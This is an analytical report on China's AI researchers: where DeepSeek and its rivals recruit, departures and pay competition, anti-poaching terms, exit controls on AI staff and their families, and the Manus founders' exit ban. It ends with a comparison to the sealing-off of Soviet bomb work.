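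College Towns looked up the 18 core contributors by name and found degrees for 12 of them. Eleven of the 12 had degrees only from mainland universities, as far as their public profiles showed. The twelfth, Song Junxiao, had a doctorate from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which may or may not count as a foreign degree, depending on how Hong Kong is classified. Unless The Economist had better records for the other six, its statement is well supported for only two thirds of the group. It does not describe the whole company, since two researchers credited on another DeepSeek paper earned their doctorates in Texas and Australia.

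Despite these errors, both sources suggest that DeepSeek recruited mainly from Chinese universities. Merged profiles make foreign experience look more common than it is, so the true share of staff trained entirely in China may well be higher than 53.5 percent.

### How Liang managed them

Liang has presented DeepSeek's home-grown staff as a source of pride. Asked about the belief that the best AI researchers were outside China, he said the people who made V2, an earlier model, were "all local". He added that the top 50 researchers might not be in China, but that perhaps DeepSeek could create such people itself. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* quotes the interview.

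The industry analyst Dylan Patel, quoted in College Towns, says DeepSeek recruited at universities such as Peking and Zhejiang, often without deciding a new employee's role in advance. 冯 (2026), in *DeepSeek无人创业* ("Nobody from DeepSeek starts a company"), describes a research group with only two levels, Liang and the researchers. The researchers do not clock in, work overtime or have formal performance reviews. If a young researcher has a good idea, the company can give it resources, which in AI are largely computing time.

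Liang favors short hours because he thinks people can rarely do high-quality work for more than six to eight hours a day, and that tired researchers make bad decisions that waste expensive computing power. Short hours are unusual in Chinese technology. Returnees told The Economist about long hours at other fast-growing firms. In 2021 China's Supreme People's Court declared that the "996" schedule, 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, was illegal.

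These flattering descriptions of DeepSeek come mostly from Liang, outside analysts and journalists who name no employees, and a reputation for short hours helps a company recruit. Staff turnover is easier to check. A recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) says DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have kept their staff far better than the large technology firms. That fits the favourable accounts, though good pay could also explain it.

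Publishing its work has also helped DeepSeek keep staff, according to Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek's Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*. When R1 became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, its makers gained recognition that a secretive laboratory could not easily have given them. But any rival could also use the papers to identify researchers to hire.

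DeepSeek has since grown and is hiring experienced engineers. College Towns put its staff at about 150 in early 2025. By November 2026 it had several hundred, and it had announced in June that it wanted to at least double every department. *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* (Chow, 2026) reported an early sign of the change, the hiring of an experienced engineer from a trading firm to help turn DeepSeek's models into agents. In September the company advertised about 150 more jobs, all for engineers with two to ten years' experience and none in research (Tao, 2026, *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*). With so many new people and roles, DeepSeek may find it hard to keep the informal habits of a small group of recent graduates.

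Its ownership has changed too. Liang used to avoid outside investors, especially government-linked ones, because he feared interference, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tech.co's *DeepSeek Is Avoiding Investors, Fears Outside Influence*. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion. Liyanage (2026), in *DeepSeek Funding Round Hits Record $7.4B*, reports that most investors joined a partnership run by Liang and received no voting rights. China's state AI fund was the only investor to receive direct shares and a vote. This gives the government a formal say in the company, though it falls far short of control over researchers' daily work. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that Liang has promised investors that DeepSeek will keep developing open-source models.

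### Leaving for another Chinese company

DeepSeek probably also sought outside funding to keep staff. Its employees had stock options, but no outside investor had valued the company. *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* (Liu, 2026) quotes an industry insider who said in April 2026 that the funding was likely meant to price those options and let employees cash them in, and that it came "too late". Several prominent researchers had already left.

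The table shows departures from DeepSeek that 冯 lists and two from Qwen, Alibaba's AI model team, that Geopolitechs reports in *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead*.

| Researcher | Left | Date | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | DeepSeek | November 2025 | Xiaomi, to lead its AI laboratory |
| Wang Bingxuan | DeepSeek | late 2025 | Tencent |
| Ruan Chong | DeepSeek | January 2026 | DeepRoute.ai, a self-driving company |
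| Guo Daya | DeepSeek | April 2026 | ByteDance |
| Hui Binyuan | Alibaba's Qwen | January 2026 | Meta |
| Lin Junyang | Alibaba's Qwen | March 2026 | his own start-up in Shanghai |

The four who left DeepSeek all belonged to the Key Team of 31 in the 2025 study, so the company lost about an eighth of that group in roughly half a year. Turnover among the rest seems to have been lower. KrASIA's article *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* counts ten former employees among the nearly 300 contributors to V4, though people who left before contributing to V4 would not be counted. DeepSeek credits former staff, which probably explains why the Hoover Institution still found 31 people on every paper in 2026.

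Departures have become rare since the funding. Senior employees hold options in the company, which is worth more than 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion) and shared by only a few hundred people. In mid-November, 冯 wrote that almost nobody had ever left DeepSeek to start a company. About two weeks later, ChinaTechNews mentioned one recent case.

Alibaba lost more people at once. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, announced his resignation on social media on 4 March 2026. Yu Bowen, who led post-training (the later stages that shape a model's behaviour), left the same day, and several younger researchers reportedly resigned too. KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* quotes one who wrote, "Qwen is nothing without its people." It also cites an estimate that losing the whole group could delay Qwen by at least six months to a year.

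The reported reasons for leaving were about the company, not the government. Caixin Global (2026) mentions disagreements over strategy. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) cites a source close to the team who said that Alibaba sets different teams to work on the same project, and that Lin had been competing with a well-known researcher the company had brought in. The Qwen researchers protested and left at the same time, whereas Hirschman feared that people who could leave would not bother to protest. Lin then started a company, while Karl-Heinrich Riewe's strike at Obninsk had led to a labour camp.

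ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had the largest outflow. ChinaTechNews, citing the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team, Seed, within a year, and that about 30 of them joined Tencent. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left the large Chinese technology firms. Many started companies, and others took jobs outside the technology industry, including a former Baidu vice-president who now runs a heavy machinery maker's AI institute.

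The competition has driven pay up sharply. In late 2025 a large company offered core engineers at model start-ups triple their salaries, and the start-ups had to offer around 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year to keep them. Recruiters say that a senior DeepSeek researcher would now expect at least twice that. Unnamed sources cited by Wang (2026), in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, say Guo's pay at ByteDance could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year. That figure depends on the value of stock options, and recruiters gain from talk of high salaries. But the moves are well documented, and so many people probably would not have switched companies without competing offers.

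### Agreements that restrict movement

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from working for a rival for some time after leaving. China's Labour Contract Law allows such agreements for senior staff and others who know company secrets. The restriction can last at most two years, and the former employer must pay the employee monthly compensation while it applies.

Zhou Chang, a former technical head of Alibaba's large-model team, joined ByteDance in 2024 to lead work on models that handle images as well as text. Alibaba then filed for arbitration to enforce his noncompete agreement, Caixin Global (2026) reports. One case cannot show how often companies enforce these agreements, but if ByteDance had enforced its own strictly, about 30 of its engineers could hardly have joined Tencent within a year. A company prepared to pay millions of dollars for a researcher may also be prepared to cover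 the damages for breaking a noncompete.

Liang restricted employers instead of employees by making investors promise not to recruit DeepSeek's staff or finance any rival companies those staff might start, according to GMT8 Press' *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise*. Tencent, which had hired Wang Bingxuan about six months earlier, was one of those investors. If Tencent accepted the condition, DeepSeek's researchers lost one of their richest potential employers without agreeing to anything themselves. 冯 adds that the second funding round brought in still more prominent investors, who now have their own reasons not to unsettle the team.

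The agreement is private, and it probably worries DeepSeek's researchers less than a travel ban would because it came with valuable options, but it still reduces their mobility. If many investors accepted similar terms from several leading laboratories, changing employers could become difficult without any action by the state.

### Whether competition could replace an open border

If China stopped all its AI researchers from leaving the country, an engineer at ByteDance who disliked a new manager could still move to Tencent, and ByteDance would still have to pay enough to keep them. Soviet bomb designers could not choose between employers, and China's bomb designers depended on a powerful patron, Marshal Nie Rongzhen, for good conditions. DeepSeek's researchers can get good conditions without a patron because other companies want to hire them.

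Chinese AI companies can therefore recruit and manage researchers without coercion, competing for them with money, computing power and interesting work, even under a government that can punish its critics. Since nearly all the reported bidding in 2025 and 2026 was between Chinese companies, it might well continue if China stopped researchers from leaving. Foreign offers may still have helped to push pay up, and these figures do not show how far pay would fall without them.

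Competition among employers does not protect researchers from laws that bind every company. It helps a small elite most, because an average engineer who complains is much easier to replace. ChinaTechNews reports that companies now look almost exclusively for graduates of top universities who went straight to a leading laboratory and delivered complete projects there.

The number of employers could also shrink. The same recruiter who praised DeepSeek's stability estimates that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model. Engineers with other skills can move to car makers or drug companies, but pre-training specialists have few other employers to choose from. If mergers left only two or three such companies, each partly owned by the state, these specialists would be closer to the position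 of physicists in a closed city.

Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* treats DeepSeek's reliance on Chinese graduates as a strength, writing that "talent that never left the country" is building China's frontier AI. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, concludes from the Hoover study that American visa rules cannot hold back people who never needed a visa. Such people may also be easier for China to keep. They have no former supervisor at an American university to recommend them and fewer friends at American companies, and they may never have lived in an English-speaking country. A government that can staff its laboratories from its own universities also has less to lose if exit controls discourage researchers abroad from coming home.

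This argument is partly persuasive, but a foreign degree matters less once someone's work is famous. Guo trained at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, in a joint programme with Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, and any AI company could see his name on the R1 paper. College Towns reports that after R1 appeared, Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, urged the United States to "steal their best engineers". Hui's move from Qwen to Meta shows that at least one American company was hiring from China's leading laboratories in early 2026.

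Even so, all four of the prominent researchers who left DeepSeek joined Chinese employers. They may have preferred these employers for the same reasons of work, money and family that bring other researchers home. They may also have had limited choice, since DeepSeek had made some employees hand in their passports, according to press reports from March 2025. Their moves alone don't show whether they were free to leave China, because a researcher with an offer of 100 million yuan from ByteDance has little reason to try.

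## China's exit controls on AI workers and the Manus founders

In early 2025, DeepSeek restricted some of its staff by collecting their passports. By late 2026, senior AI staff at several private Chinese firms needed the state's permission to go abroad, as did the spouses and children of some executives.

The Chinese government has restricted AI workers in two ways, which news reports often confuse. Officials have given unpublished instructions to particular people and companies, known only from what unnamed insiders told journalists. The government has also published a regulation on leaving and entering the country, in force since 15 September 2026. For most affected researchers, the unpublished instructions are the more serious restriction, because they apply to people who have broken no rule.

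### Instructions known only from insiders

| First reported | Measure | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Officials advise against travel to the United States | Leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek restricts foreign travel, and its parent company holds passports | Some research and development staff |
| 26 May 2026 | Government agencies require approval before travel abroad | Top AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek |
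| 28 September 2026 | Agencies extend the approval requirement to relatives | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives |

The Wall Street Journal first reported that Chinese authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the US. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) dates the report to Friday, 28 February, while The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* gives 1 March, probably because of the time difference. There was no formal ban, but Nover (2025) describes warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek's parent company is based. A few weeks earlier, President Xi Jinping had urged AI leaders to maintain a "sense of national duty". According to The Asia Business Daily, the authorities also wanted returning travellers to report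 in detail on whom they had met.

In March 2025, The Information reported, citing three people familiar with DeepSeek, that the company's executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely. Later accounts disagree about who was responsible. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* blames the government in its first sentence, then attributes the confiscation to DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* does not settle the question. Nobody has shown that officials asked for the restriction, but they were paying close attention to DeepSeek. The Zhejiang government had begun to screen investors before they could meet the company's leaders.

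An employer that holds a worker's passport has not legally imposed an exit ban. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, make this distinction for public officials, whose employers often keep their travel documents. Border officers enforce a ban only when a competent authority has formally ordered one. The practical difference is small, since a researcher can't board an international flight without a passport and will probably have to explain why they want it back.

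The state's own approval requirement became public more than a year later. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that people now needed permission to travel abroad if agencies considered their advanced AI work strategically important. The requirement began earlier in 2026, but the month is not public.

The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* summarises the same story and adds that researchers were handing their passports to their employers, sometimes under company policy and sometimes on government guidance. It incorrectly dates the passport handovers at DeepSeek to "earlier this year", which would mean 2026 rather than 2025.

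Nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state-owned companies in China already faced exit limits such as travel approval, and these sometimes covered their families (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). In 2026, agencies began to treat some employees of private companies the same way.

Most recently, China extended its travel curbs to relatives. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report of 28 September, reports that some spouses and children must get Beijing's approval even for short trips. This is not an outright ban, and Bloomberg's sources did not know whether it covers the families of everyone on the list. They said the government plans to add more people over time. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, two sources said that agencies had already told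 several specialists to seek approval for their relatives' trips.

吳 reports that the official purpose is to prevent leaks through close relatives. Outsiders suspect that the government wants to stop whole families from leaving together. Their explanation fits the measure better, because a child knows nothing about training language models that could leak, and an engineer whose family is still in China is likely to return from a conference abroad.

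Reports of all four measures rely on anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal, The Information and Bloomberg published consistent accounts, so the main facts are probably right. But the details that matter most to a researcher remain secret, such as who is on the list, which office decides and how often it refuses.

### What the published regulation allows

The regulation is Order No. 841 of the State Council, China's cabinet. Mok (2026), in *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*, dates its promulgation to 22 July 2026. The government announced it on 31 July, which is why many reports use that date. It took effect on 15 September.

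Article 4 gives three grounds on which the authorities can ban a Chinese citizen from leaving. The table is based on Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), an English translation published with the Chinese text.

| Conduct | Who can decide | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally, where the person has served administrative detention for it | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
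| Unlawful or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years from the return to China |
| Breaking export control, technology trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No limit given |

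The third ground, breaking technology rules, matters most to AI workers and is the only one without a fixed time limit. Someone banned for document fraud, by contrast, can expect to travel again within three years of finishing the penalty. Zhou (2026) points out this omission in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a guide for multinational companies.

Specialists disagree about when the article allows exit bans. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that studies export controls, thinks it provides a clear legal basis for them wherever national security may be at risk, even if the person has not broken an export rule. Song and Guan read the third ground more narrowly, as requiring both a violation and a possible danger to industrial or technological security. They say the authorities may not stop people merely because of their occupation or employer.

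The wording of the third ground supports Song and Guan. But the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since July 2013, already let State Council departments stop citizens from leaving the country if they might endanger national security and interests, whether or not they had broken an export rule. The new regulation's narrower wording therefore gives little protection to a researcher with a clean record.

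The regulation added less power than many headlines suggested. It made technology an explicit reason for an exit ban and named the commerce ministry among the bodies that can order one. Article 6 also requires the authority that orders a ban to tell the citizen in writing the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge it.

Under a wide exception to that duty, the authority may withhold the notice if giving it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". A ban for technology offences will often involve national security, so AI workers are among the people most likely to go without notice. They might learn of the ban only at passport control and be unable to challenge it before then.

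Article 3 could affect ordinary conference trips. Travellers must give true reasons for their journeys, and officials may ask for documents and electronic data to check them. Anyone who writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. If a researcher mentions a conference but not a job interview planned for the next day, an official might treat the omission as a false statement and refuse exit. How officials will use this power is unknown.

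### The government's reasons and the gaps in what is known

Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) says the regulation's official aims are to standardise how people leave and enter the country, protect travellers' rights, and safeguard sovereignty, security and development interests. The Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) mentions new challenges from China's opening to the world. Song and Guan report that officials told a press briefing they mainly wanted to fill gaps in three areas: the safety of Chinese travellers, the entry of foreigners, and the agencies that arrange travel documents.

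None of this explains why the government wanted a specific ban for technology offences. In the ministries' published Q&A, carried by Zhitongcaijing (2026), officials present the exit bans as an improvement that the 2013 law had authorised.

Chinese authorities have published no comparable explanation of the approval requirement for AI staff. The requirement's legal basis is also unclear, because Song and Guan find no general system of exit approval in the new regulation. The Next Web reports that the formal justification is the staff's access to information that might count as a state or commercial secret, so the approvals may rest on secrecy rules instead.

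Nobody outside the government can yet say how strictly it will enforce Article 4. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told the news agency AFP that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) also reports his view that only actual cases will show outsiders how China uses its wide remit. No ban on an AI worker under Article 4 has become public.

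How widely the third ground applies also depends on which technologies count as controlled, and that list may soon grow. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the controls would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. Transferring the technology itself, or installing it on servers abroad, would come under closer oversight.

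If the proposal becomes law, an engineer who takes a model's training methods to a foreign employer could more easily break an export rule and so fall under Article 4. Song and Guan already advise companies to consider whether a conversation or a portable device could count as a transfer of controlled technology, and they name AI among the fields where research staff need particular care.

### Manus moves to Singapore

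The founders of Manus tried to move a whole company out of China, which an individual researcher cannot do. Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Its first product was a browser extension that gave users several AI models in one place.

In March 2025 the company released Manus, an agent that can carry out tasks such as market research or travel bookings with little supervision. Manus is built around large language models, so its makers are not a frontier laboratory like DeepSeek. Videos of the agent at work spread quickly and attracted the American venture capital firm Benchmark, which invested $75 million. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) dates the investment to April, while *China Blocks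 Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (China Money Network, 2026) dates it to May.

That summer the company moved to Singapore, closed most of its operations in China and laid off staff there. The known reason for the move was American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms, which the company got around by re-incorporating its parent company in Singapore, according to China Money Network. The founders may also have wanted distance from the Chinese government, but the public record doesn't establish that.

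Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion, and China's commerce ministry began a review in January 2026. Reports emerged in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. CISTEC mentions the reported ban on Xiao in its discussion of Article 4. Both men must have been in China at the time, because Chinese border police could not have stopped them from leaving Singapore.

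Article 4 cannot have been the basis for the ban, since it took effect six months later, but the 2013 law was broad enough to allow the ban. The authorities have not published their grounds, so outsiders cannot tell whether they accused the founders of an offence or only wanted them available during the review.

On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. Meta had maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it began to carry out the order. By June it had separated its data from Manus's and told its staff to phase out the product, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). The founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back.

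On 11 August Manus announced that it would be independent again. It told some users that it would delete whatever they had created since the day Meta bought the company, to meet "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". *Efter stoppad Meta-affär* (Stenlund, 2026) confirms that the founders and investors bought the company back from Meta, though the final price is not public.

### Where Manus stands now

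On 8 October, Butterfly Effect announced it had raised more than $500 million. The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent took part. Deutscher cites a reported valuation of $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars, cites a report that annualised revenue had grown from $100 million at the time of Meta's purchase to about $500 million by June.

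The company is partly moving back to China. It has considered incorporating a joint venture there, which could lead to a Hong Kong listing in 2027 or later. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) reports that the company plans to hire in China and abroad. It is not publicly known whether Xiao and Ji can now leave China.

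The founders' company is apparently worth more on paper than before the Chinese government blocked its sale to Meta. But a valuation in a funding round is less useful to them than the proceeds of a sale, and they lost the chance to work at Meta, as they had chosen to do. The result so far is close to ideal for the government, because it prevented an American company from keeping the team, and the team went on improving its product.

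### Whether a company can take its founders abroad

Manus had a Singaporean parent, an American investor, few remaining staff in China and eventually an American owner. But its founders' citizenship had not changed, and at least two of them were in China when the authorities barred them from leaving. In 1934, Soviet officials similarly stopped Pyotr Kapitsa from returning to his laboratory in Cambridge.

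It is less clear how much the exit ban contributed to the end of the deal. A Chinese agency cannot directly enforce an order in California, so Meta presumably had other reasons to obey. Manus would have been hard to run with its chief executive confined to another country, and Meta may also have wanted to protect its other business with Chinese companies. The timing fits the explanation that the exit ban mattered, because the ban reportedly came a month before the formal order, but neither Meta nor the Chinese government has confirmed it.

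The case also doesn't show what would have happened if both founders had stayed in Singapore. China might have pressured their relatives, colleagues or investors, or it might have accepted the sale. Founders who have moved their families abroad and no longer need to visit China would be harder for China to pressure. Other founders are likely to conclude that a foreign company gives them little protection unless they stay abroad themselves.

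New investment rules have since narrowed the route that Manus took. Premier Li Qiang signed Order No. 837, a regulation on outbound investment, on 5 May 2026, eight days after the order to Meta, and it took effect on 1 July, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026). The government must already have been preparing the regulation, because it could hardly have drafted one of this scope in eight days, even though the timing suggests a response to Manus.

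In a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, Lan, Wang and Xie (2026) write that the rules now cover individuals who live in China as well as companies, and a wider range of cross-border transfers. The rules also create a security review for outbound investment and more specific penalties. A founder who personally sets up a foreign parent company and then transfers a Chinese firm's assets to it is now much more likely to need the government's consent.

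Song and Guan advise technology companies to check several situations against the rules on exports, data and foreign investment. These include relocating a core team and changing control of the company in a way that moves technology abroad, both of which Manus had done.

### The case for the controls

China's concern about foreign recruiters has some basis. Within about a month, Meta bought Manus and hired Hui Binyuan from Alibaba's Qwen team. InternetUA, summarising Bloomberg, reports that the purchase of Manus increased officials' fears of losing technology and talent. It also reports that officials turned to the private sector because many of China's best AI specialists developed their skills after ChatGPT appeared, mostly in private companies, where the existing rules for state employees did not apply.

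A second reason is the risk of leaks. According to Timsina, the authorities were worried in 2025 that travelling experts might reveal confidential information about China's progress. This argument is stronger for unfinished models and failed experiments than for published work, of which DeepSeek produces a good deal. Knowing what did not work can save a competitor months of work.

The third reason is that a foreign government might arrest a Chinese researcher. Officials were thinking of Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the telecommunications company Huawei, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at the request of the United States. They feared that Washington could use an AI executive as a bargaining chip in the same way. China and the United States have since accused each other of stealing the capabilities of AI models, which makes such an arrest easier to imagine. However, no AI researcher is known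 to have been arrested as Meng was.

These reasons justify different measures. The fear of arrest supports a warning against travel to the United States and to countries that might extradite people there, which many researchers would probably welcome. The fear of leaks supports rules about what people may discuss and which devices they may carry. Neither gives the state a good reason to decide whether an executive's daughter can spend a week in Japan, a control that makes sense mainly as a way to prevent emigration.

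### The warning that people will leave sooner

Bloomberg's report on the relatives warns, according to InternetUA, that the controls may force specialists with international ambitions to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. The agencies list people who are already important. Students and junior engineers are not yet on the list, so the best time for them to leave is before they become valuable enough to be added.

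A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a promising engineer has a 10 percent chance each year of getting onto the list. The chance of being on it within five years is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent.

An engineer who planned to work in Hangzhou for five years and then spend time in California can no longer rely on that plan. Some people in this position will leave at once, while others will decide that California was never that important and stay, as the government wants.

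Several things weaken the warning. Young researchers are easier to replace than senior ones, and they get worse foreign offers because few people know their work. American visa rules may keep them out even if China lets them go. Many would stay under any rules because the best-paid AI jobs in China are attractive. But a country that loses its most ambitious 25-year-olds will not notice the damage for some years, and its figures on senior staff may look strong by then.

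### Evidence of effects so far

No public data measure the controls' effects, and the number of people on the approval list is secret. Xiao and Ji are the only AI founders named in reports as barred from leaving. The Next Web suggests that the controls could eventually cover several thousand researchers, and expects them to be harder to enforce on that many people than on a handful at DeepSeek. The approval requirement could be anything from mostly a nuisance, if officials approve nearly every trip within a week, to close to a ban, if they refuse most trips.

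Evidence about missed conferences is just as thin. The Asia Business Daily reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, but that was before the first report of official travel advice, and he may not have wanted to go. Nobody has published a comparison of how many Chinese authors attended conferences abroad before and after May 2026. Such a comparison would have to separate Chinese exit refusals from American visa refusals, because either could keep an author from attending a conference in the United States.

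The talent data also cannot yet show departures, because the latest retention rate, 69 percent, covers people who published at NeurIPS 2025, before the state began to require approval at private firms. Either travel limits or better pay could explain why the senior researchers who left DeepSeek stayed in China. Hui moved to Meta in January 2026, so at least one prominent person could still take a foreign job a few months before the approval requirement became public.

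Where founders register their companies is evidence against Bloomberg's warning, at least for established firms. The Next Web reports that several Chinese AI start-ups, including Moonshot, have considered moving their registration back to mainland China. They had seen what happened to Manus, and the government had signalled that companies registered abroad would find it harder to list on Chinese stock exchanges. In late April, the government had told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to refuse American capital unless they got clearance first.

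A new founder could instead react by going abroad before starting a company. Such cases would be hard to count, because if a Chinese engineer starts a company in Singapore without ever opening an office in Beijing, nobody would record it as having left China. Researchers could gather useful evidence by following a group of Chinese AI graduates over several years and noting where they register their first companies.

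If the logic of deterred return holds, some researchers abroad now think that a job in China could trap them. The approval rules for relatives should strengthen the effect for researchers with families. News of the rules has spread. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) quotes Miles Zheng, a Beijing resident who felt no panic until social media filled with warnings about 15 September. But Zheng is an ordinary citizen already living in China, and no one has surveyed Chinese AI researchers in California or London about whether the controls changed their plans.

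A researcher who has become a citizen of another country is less exposed, because Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens and China does not recognise dual nationality. The protection is incomplete, as CISTEC notes that the 2013 law also allows the authorities to stop foreigners who are suspects in criminal cases, among others. Still, someone who wants to work in China and keep the option of leaving now has a reason to get a foreign passport first. If many people did so, the controls would delay their return by the years that naturalisation takes.

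DeepSeek has the longest record of work under travel limits, assuming it has kept them since March 2025. In that time it has released new models, attracted large investments and kept most of its staff. If the limits did any harm, it was too small to distinguish from the effects of everything else that happened to the company. Better pay may also have hidden some resentment.

The next round of talent data will help only a little in judging the effect of the exit controls. Authors usually submit papers to NeurIPS in May, so most authors at the December 2026 conference chose their employers before Bloomberg revealed the approval requirement. Students now deciding between a doctorate in Beijing and one in California will not appear in the figures as workers until about 2030.

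## Whether AI research can be sealed off as bomb work was

DeepSeek's researchers may have trouble travelling abroad, but unlike the Soviet bomb designers at Sarov, they can still publish under their own names and move to another employer such as ByteDance. A government that wanted to control AI researchers as tightly as Stalin controlled his physicists would have to restrict publication and job changes as well as travel. These restrictions might harm AI research more than they harmed bomb work.

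| | Bomb programmes | Frontier AI in China |
|---|---|---|
| People who are hard to replace | perhaps a few hundred | perhaps a few hundred in each laboratory |
| Key knowledge | secret | basic methods published, details secret |
| Useful life of a skill | many years | probably much shorter |
| Employers | the state | about a dozen companies that can train large models |
| Best offers from abroad | none that a designer could accept | tens of millions of dollars a year |
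| Judge of the product | the state | customers, who can choose a rival |

### Small teams and perishable skills

The number of people matters least. According to Khidhir Hamza, about 200 specialists did the intellectual work in Iraq's bomb programme, and DeepSeek named 18 core contributors to R1 and nearly 300 contributors to V4. A government could house any of these groups in one small town. Both kinds of work have also continued after losing very good people. The Soviet Union tested a bomb without Pyotr Kapitsa, and DeepSeek released V4 although four of its 31 most regular authors had left within about half a year. Losing a whole team at once would do more harm, but a closed border at least stops a team from going abroad together.

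Bomb designers worked with secrets from the start, whereas the basic methods of AI are public and the leading companies hide the details. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside the American company Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what slows the work down. Anthropic evidently thinks a few numbers would help rivals, even without any code.

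That supports the Chinese government's fear of leaks, but exit controls could also make it harder for Chinese laboratories to learn such things. One of their few lawful ways to do so is to hire someone who has worked at an American laboratory, and that person may not come if they doubt they could leave again.

AI skills probably go out of date faster than nuclear ones. The Soviet Union kept Gernot Zippe away from secret work for two years, and he still knew more about centrifuges than anyone in the West. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved over the past year at about twice their earlier rate. An AI researcher returning after two years away would find different tools and probably different methods. A state worried about leaks could therefore impose a waiting period instead of a permanent ban. But researchers who lose contact with the rest of the field would also fall behind sooner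 than Zippe did. The claim that AI skills go out of date faster is an inference from the pace of the models, since there is no good measurement of how quickly a researcher's skills lose value.

### Employers, foreign offers and customers

If the state merged the laboratories that now compete for researchers, officials would have to notice bad management for themselves. Marshal Nie Rongzhen did this well for China's bomb designers, but a government cannot count on finding someone who would do it as well.

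Bomb designers had no foreign offers to consider. In June 2025 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received such offers. The next month Bloomberg reported that Meta was paying more than $200 million over several years to hire Pang Ruoming, who had studied in Shanghai and led Apple's work on AI models. Over four years, that would be at least $50 million a year, more than three times what Guo Daya could reportedly average at ByteDance in 2026.

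Very few people get offers like these, but a sealed laboratory would need some of those people. High foreign pay means they lose more income if they are confined, and they probably resent it more. It also gives the state more reason to confine them, because a travel ban costs much less than matching Meta's offer.

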